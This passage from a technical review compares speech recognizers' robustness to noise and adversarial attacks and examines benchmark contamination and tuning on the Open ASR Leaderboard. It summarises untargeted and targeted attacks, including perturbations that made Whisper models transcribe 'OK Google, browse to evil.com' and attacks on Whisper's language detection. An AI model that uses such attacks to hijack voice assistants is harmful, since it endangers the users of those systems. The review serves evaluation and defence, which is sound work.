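Nafez and colleagues reduced the average WER under attack to 27.8% by training on perturbations built on the public model and keeping the internal representation stable. The defence also raised the WER on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. It was weaker against a simulated attacker who knew the method and used it to train a surrogate. In the six combinations of language and model they tested this way, the WER was between 37% and 49%.

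The 2022 results for self-supervised models weaken the assumption that attacks designed to produce a chosen sentence do not transfer between recognizers, but mainly for recognizers with similar pretraining. Liao and colleagues' results weaken the same assumption for attacks that only need to produce a wrong transcript, and they do so across different recognizer designs. Nafez and colleagues' results weaken the assumption that a company's recognizer is secret, because a company that fine-tunes a public model keeps only the last stage of training private.

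None of these studies reliably got a recognizer unrelated to the surrogates to output a chosen sentence with a quiet perturbation. The 2020 conclusion about the threat is still reasonable for that case, although white-box tests remain the better measure of the worst case.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would plot each recognizer's WER against SNR and include its clean WER. Results at a single SNR can mislead because the curves can cross. In Olivier and Raj's attack through the pretrained encoder, the large wav2vec 2.0 model had a lower WER than the transformer encoder-decoder at 30 dB (3.4% against 4.1%) but a higher one at 20 dB (10.0% against 8.4%). Full curves would also let readers apply their own standard, whether imperceptibility or intelligibility. The comparison should also use the same type of limit throughout. When Olivier and Raj switched from an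 energy limit to a peak limit, six of the seven recognizers kept their relative order, but the transformer with CTC did comparatively better.

Attacks on different recognizers should use the same recordings. Abdullah and colleagues (2020) kept only recordings that every recognizer transcribed correctly. This means each recognizer starts with no errors, but it also selects easy speech, so results should be reported for both the full test set and this subset.

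Equal attack effort is hard to define because the same number of steps takes more computation on a larger network and may bring an attack closer to its full strength on one recognizer than on another. A tester could combine several attacks for each recording, double the number of steps until the WER stops rising, and report the WER at several step counts along with the computing time.

Targeted attacks should use the same target sentences for every recognizer, matched in length to the recordings. Three scores would cover the main uses: the share of attacks that produce the complete target sentence, the WER against the target, and the WER against the speaker's words.

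A transfer test should also use the same surrogate for every recognizer and state which weights and training data the surrogate shares with each one. The large wav2vec 2.0 model looked almost immune to a perturbation made with the base encoder, with a WER of 3.4% at an SNR of 30 dB. When Olivier and colleagues combined stronger surrogates at about the same SNR, a wav2vec 2.0 model of the same size, also fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, had a WER of at least 100%.

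## Whether systems that withstand noise also withstand attacks

The results so far do not justify a buyer running noise tests alone, although they take far fewer resources than attacks. Recognizers of different designs rank differently by number of errors in noise and under attack, but within one family a larger model usually does better in both.

### The scenarios in Speech Robust Bench

Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, tests speech recognition against both noise and adversarial attacks. Its 114 scenarios fall into eight groups.

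| Group | Contents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Dinner parties (CHiME-6) and meetings (AMI), with near and distant microphones | As recorded |
| Accents | English and Spanish recordings from Common Voice | As recorded |
| Synthetic voices | Computer voices reading the clean transcripts | One level |
| Noise | Hiss, everyday sounds, music, other people talking | SNR of 30 to 0 dB |
| Room acoustics | Real and simulated room responses, echo | Echo delays of 0.125 to 1 second |
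| Special effects | Changes of speed, pitch, bass, treble and so on | For example, 1.25 to 2 times normal speed |
| Audio processing | Filters, lower sampling rates, higher volume | For example, 10 to 40 times the volume |
| Attacks | A perturbation for each recording, or one for all | SNR of 40 to 10 dB |

For the last five groups, a program alters clean recordings from LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM and the Spanish part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Most alterations have four levels of severity. The paper's main text gives noise levels of 40 to 10 dB, but its settings table lists 30 to 0 dB, so anyone repeating the test would need to check the code.

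One attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), with an energy limit set by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The other uses a single perturbation shared across recordings and learned from a separate set (500 recordings for LibriSpeech). Testers have to compute both afresh for each recognizer.

### How the score weights each loss

For everything except the attacks, Shah and colleagues divide the WER degradation by $q$, an estimate of how bad the audio sounds:

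$$\text{weighted loss} = 100 \times \frac{\text{WER degradation}}{q}$$

The value $q$ comes from DNSMOS and PESQ, two automatic estimates of listeners' ratings. The scores are reversed in sign, so that worse audio gets a higher number, and rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The accent and conversation recordings have no clean original, so their $q$ comes from DNSMOS alone.

Whisper large-v2 lost 3.7 percentage points on accented English, where $q$ is 33.1, so its weighted loss is 11.2. It lost 48.6 points on dinner-party speech recorded with a distant microphone, where $q$ is 102.2, so its weighted loss is 47.6. A point lost on accented English therefore counts about three times as much as a point lost on the dinner-party recordings.

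The idea is reasonable, since badly degraded recordings are harder to transcribe. But $q$ measures sound quality, and an accent can be hard to recognize even in a perfect recording. Shah and colleagues also excluded accented recordings with a DNSMOS score below 3.4, which guarantees a low $q$ and so enlarges every loss on accents.

The mean of 50 is also arbitrary, and it affects the results because of the division by $q$. With a mean of 100 and the same standard deviation, every $q$ would be 50 higher. Accented Spanish would have 79.3 instead of 29.3, and the distant dinner party 152.2 instead of 102.2. A point lost on accented Spanish would count 1.9 times as much as one lost at the dinner party, instead of 3.5 times. The effect is largest for the mildest alterations. The weakest treble boost has a $q$ of 12.4, so each point lost there counts as eight.

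### The English results

The table gives the average weighted loss without attacks and the WER degradation under each attack in percentage points. Only the last two columns share a scale, because Shah and colleagues do not weight the attack results. The perturbations differ between recognizers, so the weights would too.

| Recognizer | Clean WER | Loss without attack | PGD | Shared perturbation |
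|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet transducer, 1.1 billion weights | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet CTC, 1.1 billion weights | 6.0% | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7% | 33.5 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
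| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Whisper large-v2 did best on the tests without attacks. Canary came fifth, although it was then first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, where Whisper large-v2 was tenth. Canary's main weaknesses were echo, real room responses, and changes in speed and pitch. Someone who only transcribes studio recordings could reasonably ignore the tests of special effects and room acoustics. Without them, Canary's average would be 18.2 against 15.7 for Whisper large-v2, a gap of 2.5 instead of 4.5.

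The average also depends heavily on conversational speech. Conversations recorded with near and distant microphones count as separate categories, which together make up 65% of Whisper large-v2's total. Part of that share reflects the difficulty of spontaneous speech.

Wav2vec 2.0 large went from last place to first under PGD. The rank correlation between the PGD column and the column without attacks is about −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. With nine recognizers, that is too close to zero to show that noise-resistant systems do worse under attack, but it does not suggest that they do better.

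The reversal looks less convincing when the results for audiobooks and TED talks are separate.

| Recognizer | PGD on LibriSpeech | PGD on TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| Canary | 61.7 | not reported |

On LibriSpeech, Whisper large-v2 had the smallest loss of the 15 recognizers with published figures, just ahead of wav2vec 2.0 large. Nearly all of wav2vec 2.0's advantage comes from the TED talks. Canary's figure in the main table covers only audiobooks, so it can't be compared with the others there.

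Shah and colleagues note the contrast between the two collections but do not explain it. The attack may not have worked properly on the TED talks. White noise raised wav2vec 2.0 large's WER on them by 24.7 points, more than PGD did, and HuBERT XL's by 17.3 points, nearly as much as PGD. These results are possible because the noise was 10 dB louder than the attack, according to the table of settings, but an optimized perturbation normally does far more damage than white noise even when it is much weaker. On the same talks, white noise raised Whisper large-v2's WER by 2.6 points and PGD raised it by 63.6.

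### One entry in the Spanish average

Canary had the worst average weighted loss in Spanish of six recognizers because of a single entry, for accented speech. The table gives each average with and without accented speech. MMS is a multilingual model with the wav2vec 2.0 design.

| Recognizer | Loss on accents | Average loss | Average without accents | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 65.0 |
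| MMS | 26.3 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 53.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, Spanish | 31.6 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 71.0 |
| Whisper base | 62.0 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 159.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, Spanish | 45.6 | 69.4 | 73.4 | 33.8 |
| Canary | 699.9 | 120.3 | 23.7 | 84.3 |

The weighting multiplies Canary's degradation of 205 points on accented speech by 3.4, because $q$ is 29.3. When averaged over the seven categories, the weighted score adds 100 points to an average that would otherwise be about 20.

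Weighting exaggerated Canary's poor result, but Canary also ranks last without it. On the six of seven Spanish categories for which Shah and colleagues publish unweighted losses, Canary averages 44.4 points, compared with 34.9 for the next-worst recognizer, Whisper base. The underlying problem is that one very large WER can dominate a mean. If Canary had returned an empty transcript for every accented recording, its weighted average would have been 67.5 and it would have ranked fifth. It would have ranked second if Shah and colleagues had used the median category instead of the mean.

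A loss of 205 points is still a serious failure, and a company with callers from many Spanish-speaking countries should care about it more than about the other six categories. But the cause could be a few runaway transcripts, a wrong setting, or a general inability to recognize the accents. The average doesn't show which it is, but reading twenty of the transcripts probably would.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a test of recognizers on African-accented English, contains a similar case. The large Parakeet transducer had error rates of 35% and 24% on two of the three subsets in its noise test and 212% on the third. Its average of 90% ranks it 18th of 19 systems, but it would rank tenth on the first two subsets alone.

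### Size, training data, language and gender

Shah and colleagues found that larger models generally lost less accuracy, with and without attacks. This held among similarly designed models within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not for HuBERT. Training data appeared to have only a minor influence. The table shows unweighted losses on LibriSpeech for two groups of related models.

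| Recognizer | Weights | Training audio | Loss without attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 74 million | 680,000 hours | 19.8 | 96.7 |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 680,000 hours | 9.2 | 71.1 |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 680,000 hours | 6.0 | 51.9 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 million | 680,000 hours | 3.5 | 43.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million | 960 hours | 18.9 | 44.3 |
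| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 million | 60,000 hours | 12.6 | 58.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" | 317 million | 63,000 hours | 13.6 | 61.0 |

With the training data held constant, a larger Whisper model did better in both tests. Among the three wav2vec 2.0 models, which are equally large, more audio went with a smaller loss without attacks and a larger loss under PGD. So data seems to matter in this family, but in opposite directions. (On TED talks, the "robust" version and the original both lost 17.9 points to PGD.)

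This may be why the overall trend for data looks flat. The count of hours also combines the transcribed speech used to train Whisper with the mostly untranscribed speech used to train wav2vec 2.0. The finding is therefore weak evidence that a developer would gain little from collecting more speech.

The shared perturbation behaved differently from PGD. Shah and colleagues remark that one perturbation works less well across recordings on the smaller Whisper models. On TED talks, the loss rose steadily with model size, from 1.3 points for the tiny model to 9.0 for the large one. But on LibriSpeech, the tiny model had the biggest loss of the five (22.5 points) and the medium model the smallest (1.7), so this pattern is doubtful.

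Transducers lost the least accuracy under noise, while CTC models lost the least under attack. Recognizers with a lower WER on clean speech tended to lose less in both settings, but the relationship was much weaker for attacks.

Most multilingual recognizers lost more accuracy in Spanish than in English. With everyday noise, Whisper large-v2 lost 7.4 points in Spanish and 2.0 in English. Under the PGD attack, all four multilingual systems did worse on Spanish audiobooks than on English ones. Whisper large-v2 lost 65.0 points in Spanish and 43.6 in English, while Canary lost 84.3 in Spanish and 61.7 in English.

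The amount of training speech in each language may explain only part of the difference. On French audiobooks, noise worsened Whisper large-v2's score by only 3.5 points and Canary's by 5.2, compared with 9.6 for Canary in Spanish. The Spanish recordings themselves may also be harder to recognize.

The recognizers did worse on average for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED-LIUM, Common Voice and AMI, as measured by the log ratio of women's WER to men's. The gap was widest in Spanish, and Canary appeared to have the largest gap of the recognizers. Attacks on LibriSpeech also raised Whisper large-v2's WER more for women than for men. Shah and colleagues find this surprising because the attack does not target particular frequencies.

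The difference changes direction between collections, which suggests that much of it comes from the individual speakers rather than gender itself. The TED-LIUM test set has ten men and six women, and the Spanish one has ten of each. With so few people, one woman with a strong accent or a poor microphone could shift the result noticeably. An auditor would need many more speakers, and confidence intervals computed by resampling speakers instead of utterances, before calling a recognizer biased.

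### The 2022 attacks on Whisper

In 2022, Olivier and Raj tested whether Whisper's unusual resistance to noise extended to attacks. They used LibriSpeech recordings, 75 for PGD and 17 for the much slower targeted attack. As a baseline, they ran the same tests on a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The last column gives the number of recordings that the recognizer transcribed as "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

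| Recognizer | Clean WER | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 17 of 17 |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 14 of 17 |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 |
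| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 |

The baseline and Whisper small make the most useful comparison because they have similar sizes and similar WERs on clean speech. In white noise, Whisper small's WER was 37 points lower than the baseline's, but under PGD at 35 dB the two differed by half a point. Olivier and Raj conclude that training on a huge and varied collection of speech made Whisper robust to noise but not to untargeted attacks.

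The targeted attack succeeded every time against the baseline but on only about 72% of recordings against the five multilingual Whisper models, and it usually needed a louder perturbation for the larger ones. The average SNR was 26.6 dB for Whisper large, compared with 37 dB for the baseline. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help models resist this attack.

The evidence is weak because 9 successes in 17 has a 95% margin of error of about ±24 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent, since it counts an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB but reports average SNRs below 30 dB for the two largest models.

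Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection, which runs before transcription. Olivier and Raj used PGD to make the medium model detect the wrong language, with only 30 steps and a perturbation at 45 dB. The effect was worst for languages with little training data. The WER exceeded 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian, and rose by 16 to 60 points in well-represented languages such as English and Italian. A single perturbation, learned from 70 sentences, raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested. A test that covers only English would underestimate this risk for most of Whisper's languages.

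### Training with noise

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) examined the question by changing how recognizers were trained instead of comparing finished products. They used a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC, two similar encoder-decoder models with recurrent layers, and a transformer. They trained each of the four on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: without alterations, with small changes of speed, and with changes of speed plus background noise and echo.

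They then tested each version on 300 noisy recordings and ran the Carlini and Wagner attack 300 times, with up to 3,000 steps each time. The table compares training without alterations to training with all of them. The last column shows the difference in peak level between the speech and the perturbation, so a lower number means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

| Recognizer | WER in noise | Attack success | Peak difference |
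|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB |
| Recurrent model 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB |
| Recurrent model 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB |

Training with noise clearly improved the two recurrent models' recognition in noise and also made them harder to attack. The perturbations needed about 1.5 times the amplitude for one model and 1.6 times for the other. The remaining two models gained little in either test. Pizzi and colleagues point out that these two rely more on pretrained parts, and that wav2vec 2.0's pretraining already included noisy speech.

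The attack still succeeded in at least 96% of cases against three of the four models, so Pizzi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that noise training improves robustness to attacks "across the board". Chance may also explain some of the wav2vec 2.0 results. With changes of speed alone, the peak difference fell from 35.4 to 29.6 dB, a larger improvement than noise training produced in any model. With changes of speed plus noise and echo, it was 35.4 dB again. Adding noise could conceivably cancel the benefit, but variation between training runs is a more likely explanation.

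The paper's statistical test compares the 300 adversarial examples for one trained model with the 300 for another, so it can't show whether the same training procedure would produce the same difference again. Training each version five times with different random seeds would test this.

Training directly on attacks has a larger effect. In Nafez and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models, standard adversarial training more than halved the average WER under transferred attacks, to 42.8%, but raised the clean WER by about four points, to 20.3%.

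### Why the findings are compatible

Olivier and Raj found that noise robustness "does not carry over" to attacks, while Pizzi and colleagues found that noise training helps against them. These findings seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Olivier and Raj based their conclusion mainly on untargeted attacks, which Pizzi and colleagues did not run. The studies roughly agree on targeted attacks. In both, it was somewhat harder to make the more noise-resistant system output a chosen sentence, but the attacks usually still succeeded.

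The studies also looked at noise robustness with different causes. Whisper's comes from training on varied data without added noise, while Pizzi and colleagues added noise to a small training set. Results from Speech Robust Bench suggest that the cause matters. Larger Whisper models lost less accuracy both with and without attacks, while wav2vec 2.0 models trained on more audio lost less only in the tests without attacks.

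A simple model shows how systems can rank the same way in both tests while all of them remain vulnerable. Suppose a recognizer's decision depended only on a weighted sum of the $n$ samples in the recording, with weights $w$. For a perturbation with norm $r$, the typical change under random noise and the largest possible change are

$$\text{random: } \frac{r\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } r\,\|w\|_2$$

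Random noise is less harmful than an attack because its effects on different samples mostly cancel out. Any change to the recognizer that makes $\|w\|_2$ smaller helps equally against both, so random noise would still need $\sqrt{n}$ times the amplitude of an attack to do the same damage, where $n$ is the number of samples. LibriSpeech test recordings average 7.4 seconds, or about 119,000 samples, which makes this factor about 345, or 51 dB.

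In all five multilingual sizes of Whisper, a PGD attack at 40 dB did about as much damage as white noise at 0 dB, or slightly more. The large model's word error rate was 34.1% under attack and 32.6% under noise, and the tiny model's was 96.1% and 93.2%. Each increase in size lowered both error rates, but the attack remained about as damaging as noise roughly 40 dB louder.

The LibriSpeech transformer does not fit the pattern. White noise at 0 dB hurt it more than PGD did at 35 dB, and the noise had 56 times the amplitude of the PGD perturbation. Real recognizers are not weighted sums, and they can respond differently to loud and tiny disturbances. A recognizer can learn to find words under heavy hiss and still be sensitive to small changes in the directions an attacker would choose.

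Randomized smoothing adds noise to every recording before recognition, so it relies more directly on noise robustness. Olivier and Raj tried it briefly on Whisper base. With moderate noise, the WER under a PGD attack at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the WER on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. A recognizer that tolerated the added noise better would lose less accuracy on clean speech, so noise robustness can help indirectly even where it offers little protection by itself.

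### Whether one attack tests every design equally

All these comparisons assume that the attack is about equally good at finding errors in each recognizer, but there are reasons to doubt this. Olivier and Raj found that the standard Carlini and Wagner attack had trouble with Whisper because the first piece of text was especially hard to change. They doubled the weight of that piece in the loss to get the results above. With the standard version, Whisper would have looked much more robust to targeted attacks than it is.

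Pizzi and colleagues found large differences between designs under identical settings. When the models were trained on unaltered data, the attack took an average of 19 steps to first produce the target sentence against the transformer and 454 against the first recurrent model. The two recurrent models differ only in their vocabulary of word pieces and their language model, yet the peak difference was 15 dB larger for the second. That gap is several times the effect of noise training, so a difference between designs could easily hide a training effect or be mistaken for one.

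The apparent robustness of wav2vec 2.0 to attack is especially suspect. Prescott and colleagues attacked Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 base on LibriSpeech with 100 steps of PGD, which could change each audio sample by up to 0.5% of the recording's peak amplitude. The attack raised Whisper's WER to 76.8%, but wav2vec 2.0's to only 17.4%. Even with four times that limit, wav2vec 2.0's WER was only 34.1%.

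Nafez and colleagues obtained much higher error rates with their own version of PGD, which carries momentum from one step to the next. Their limit allows each sample to move by up to 4.5% of the speech's typical amplitude. For speech whose peak is ten times its typical amplitude, that is 0.45% of the peak, slightly stricter than the 0.5% limit in the other study. The table averages their results across three languages for public models that they had not fine-tuned. XLSR is a large multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0.

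| Recognizer | Clean WER | WER under attack | CER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 25% | 143% | 85% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 23% | 148% | 83% |
| XLSR | 28% | 115% | 62% |
| MMS | 22% | 137% | 72% |

All four recognizers became useless. The wav2vec 2.0 models kept some advantage in character errors, but a much smaller one than the gap between 17.4% and 76.8%. Part of the difference must come from the recordings, because an English model tested on audiobooks like those it trained on has an easier task than a multilingual model tested on volunteers' recordings. Still, 100 steps of ordinary PGD probably understate the worst case for wav2vec 2.0, perhaps because its gradients are less useful to the attack. Running the stronger attack on the English models would show how much of their advantage is real.

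Using the same set of perturbations to test every recognizer doesn't avoid the problem either. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) trained a generator of untargeted perturbations against a single CTC model. The perturbations raised the WER of another CTC model from 2% to as much as 19% but did not work on Whisper small. A benchmark that used those files would rank Whisper first simply because the perturbations were trained against a model with a different design. Shah and colleagues avoid this error by attacking each recognizer separately.

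### Newer recognizers in noise

Nvidia has since released successors to the Canary and Parakeet models in Speech Robust Bench. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports their WERs on LibriSpeech with added music and noise. At 10 dB, Canary's WER was 2.3% and Parakeet's was 2.2%, both close to their clean scores. At −5 dB, they rose to 19.4% and 12.2%. A little noise slightly lowered Canary's WER, from 2.18% at 100 dB to 2.01% at 25 dB. The paper suggests this is because Canary's training data contained some noise, but the difference is 17 words in 10,000 and could be chance.

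Good results on clean speech do not guarantee good results in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech language models, including Gemini, with a two-step system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model reads the text. The task was to judge whether a spoken film review was positive. On clean speech, Gemini was right 90.4% of the time, two points more than the two-step system. With babble as loud as the speech, Gemini's score fell to 80.2%, 5.6 points below the two-step system.

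Tay and colleagues found that, even without an attacker, doing well with one kind of difficulty, such as background noise, did not reliably predict performance with another, such as children's or older people's voices. If results for noise do not reliably carry over to these voices, they are a poor basis for predicting what errors an attacker could find by searching for them.

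## Whether a benchmark score reflects ability outside the benchmark

Most of the results so far come from a few public collections, such as LibriSpeech, which anyone can download, study and train on. Outsiders can therefore check a published WER, but developers can also lower their WER on a test without improving recognition elsewhere.

### How a public test loses validity

Some reference transcripts are wrong. In one clip from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, the speaker begins with "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript starts at "Mr President". Another reference has "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". Artificial Analysis gives both examples in *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for which it corrected part of VoxPopuli by hand. The corrections lowered the average WER of the recognizers it tested by 3.5 percentage points. *Toward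 Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reports that a script supplied with Switchboard, an older test of telephone speech, split every contraction in the references into separate words.

Even a perfect recognizer has a word error rate (WER) above zero on a test whose reference transcripts contain mistakes. About 3% of the English reference words in VoxPopuli appear to be wrong, so a recognizer would have to reproduce some of those mistakes to get a WER below 3%.

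Contamination means that a model's training data included test material, which can be the recordings, their transcripts or other speech by the same people. In the copy of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set.

Tuning to a benchmark differs from contamination. Lebryk and colleagues define such tuning as gains in a reported score that come from a benchmark's peculiarities rather than from better transcription in general. A developer can tune to a benchmark without using the test clips. VoxPopuli's training and test parts come from the same source, so a model could learn from the training part that the transcripts often omit the opening courtesy and write "Mr" instead of "Mister". Conversely, a contaminated model doesn't necessarily score better.

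### Test text in language models' training data

Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, measured how contamination affects recognizers that use a large language model to write the transcript. LibriSpeech's audiobooks come from Project Gutenberg and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia, and developers often train language models on both sources. In the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, Tseng and colleagues found the books containing 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test transcripts (62%). They also found 10,388 of 32,796 English Common Voice transcripts (32%).

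They then trained pairs of language models from scratch. The two models in each pair differed only in that the training text of one included 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences. The contaminated models assigned these leaked sentences a higher probability. In one pair, contamination lowered the perplexity of the leaked sentences from 126.3 to 123.8. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a lower value means the model finds the text more likely.)

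Tseng and colleagues built recognizers from the largest pair of models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows the WER with the uncontaminated model, then with the contaminated one.

| LibriSpeech set | Leaked sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Development, clean | 3.59% → 3.77% | 3.28% → 2.77% |
| Development, other | 6.51% → 5.93% | 7.39% → 7.01% |
| Test, clean | 3.94% → 3.50% | 3.96% → 3.61% |
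| Test, other | 6.85% → 6.97% | 6.88% → 6.89% |

On average, the word error rate fell by 0.18 points on leaked sentences and 0.31 points on the others. If memorized text had caused the improvement, the rate should have fallen more on the leaked sentences, so these changes are probably chance variation between training runs. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the shifts in probability were too small to change which candidate text the beam search selects.

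This result covers only a mild form of contamination. The language models were trained on the text of each book once, and Tseng and colleagues did not train them further on speech. A recognizer trained on the test recordings and their transcripts could gain far more.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard has ranked speech recognizers since September 2023. Srivastav and colleagues report that it covered 86 systems from 26 organizations in March 2026. Its main ranking uses the average WER on eight English test sets: meetings, earnings calls, other financial meetings, TED talks, VoxPopuli, two parts of LibriSpeech, and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. Every set has equal weight, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

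Developers who want to add a model submit a script and their own results, and the leaderboard team reruns the script. Developers used to write separate clean-up rules for each test set, but the team now applies the same text normalization to every system, which also removes filler words. Lebryk and colleagues argue that the shared rules have merely moved the tailoring to each test set into the models, which can learn each collection's conventions.

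Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination. They use several test sets so that an unusually good result on one will stand out. At least one set in each ranking has a licence that forbids commercial use.

Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (6 May 2026) announced a further safeguard, about 30 hours of private recordings from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. The recordings form 11 sets of scripted and conversational English in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. The leaderboard publishes only averages over several sets, so that developers cannot tune a model to one accent or supplier. The default ranking still uses only public data, but readers can include the private sets.

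Including the private data changes the ranking. Appen (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 led the public ranking with an average WER of 5.33%. With the private data included, Zoom's Scribe v1 rose from fourth place to first, at 6.24%, and IBM's model dropped to second. Appen's list of the public top five doesn't include Zoom, so the fourth place is hard to check. On the private data alone, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B led with 8.46%, although it was tied for fifth in the public ranking in March.

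Appen, which sells speech data, says such shifts reveal models whose public scores overstate how well they generalize. That may be true, but the private sets also have a different mix of accents and speaking styles, so a recognizer that handles Indian English well could rise in the rankings even if nobody had tuned a model to the public sets. To separate the two explanations, a tester needs new recordings that closely resemble the public ones.

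### Three probes for tuning

In August 2026, Hume, the company behind RW-Voice-EQ Bench, published tests of 11 open recognizers. Hume sells voice products, and its private benchmark becomes more valuable if people distrust public scores. But none of the 11 recognizers is Hume's, and the company released its code, so others can repeat the tests.

All three probes use cases in which the audio gives no reason to prefer the reference transcript.

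Lebryk and colleagues looked for errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts by finding places where four recognizers all disagreed with the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 such places in 745 clips, which make up 40% of the test set. In the transcripts that human annotators had also corrected, 93% of the flagged errors were among the annotators' corrections. The researchers then counted how often each of 11 recognizers reproduced these errors. The 11 included the four used to find the errors, so each of those four was scored only on errors that the other three had flagged.

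The six recognizers with the best VoxPopuli scores (WERs of 5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors. Those with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. On the human corrections, the rates were about twice as high or more, but the recognizers ranked in nearly the same order, so the choice of panel is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

**Silenced numbers.** Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number in a recording and checked whether the recognizer wrote it anyway. The best performers supplied the missing number in up to about 40% of the LibriSpeech examples. Some of these could be guesses from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers also calculated how much the remaining audio raised the probability of the number $r$:

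$$\lambda(r)=\frac{\log p(r\mid x)-\log p(r\mid x_\emptyset)}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

Here $x$ is the recording with the number silenced and $x_\emptyset$ is complete silence. In both cases the recognizer also receives the surrounding text. Cohere's Transcribe, the top open model on the leaderboard in March, averaged 1.52 on VoxPopuli recordings. At that average, a four-character number such as "2011" is about 440 times more likely given the recording with the number silenced than given complete silence. When a synthetic voice read the same sentences, the average was 0.54, or a factor of about 9 for a four-character number.

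The evidence for tuning is a drop in the value when the voice changes but the words stay the same. A positive value alone does not prove tuning, because later words in the recording can legitimately help. Whisper large-v3's value rose from 0.70 on the real recordings to 1.01 with the synthetic voice. For voices from recent Parliament recordings, the drop was clear only for Cohere Transcribe and Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, and marginal for Microsoft's Phi-4.

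VoxPopuli's reference transcripts use "Mr", while LibriSpeech's use "Mister". LibriSpeech also contains both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each pair of spellings, Lebryk and colleagues calculated how often a recognizer matched the reference for each spelling. The lower of the two rates is the recognizer's switch rate for that pair. If a recognizer matches 95% of the references with "anyone" and 70% of those with "any one", its switch rate is 70%. A recognizer that always writes "anyone" scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 50%.

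Six of the 11 recognizers were significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and eight were above 50% for "anyone" and "any one". Switching between "Mr" and "Mister" is good evidence that a recognizer distinguishes the two collections, but it probably doesn't improve its leaderboard score, because the leaderboard closely follows Whisper's normalization rules, which turn "Mr" into "mister". The "any one" result is harder to interpret because old-fashioned prose is more likely to contain the old spelling, so a recognizer could choose correctly from the wording of the sentence.

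### Cloned voices, fresh recordings and added noise

In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird tested what triggers this behavior by keeping the words the same and changing the voice. They used a speech synthesizer to imitate speakers from the test set, speakers from recent Parliament sessions, and voices unconnected with the Parliament. The clearest example is a clip that begins "Thank you, Mr President". Six of the 11 recognizers left out "Thank you" on the original recording. Five left it out with a clone of the same speaker, one with a clone of a recent Parliament speaker, and none with an unconnected voice.

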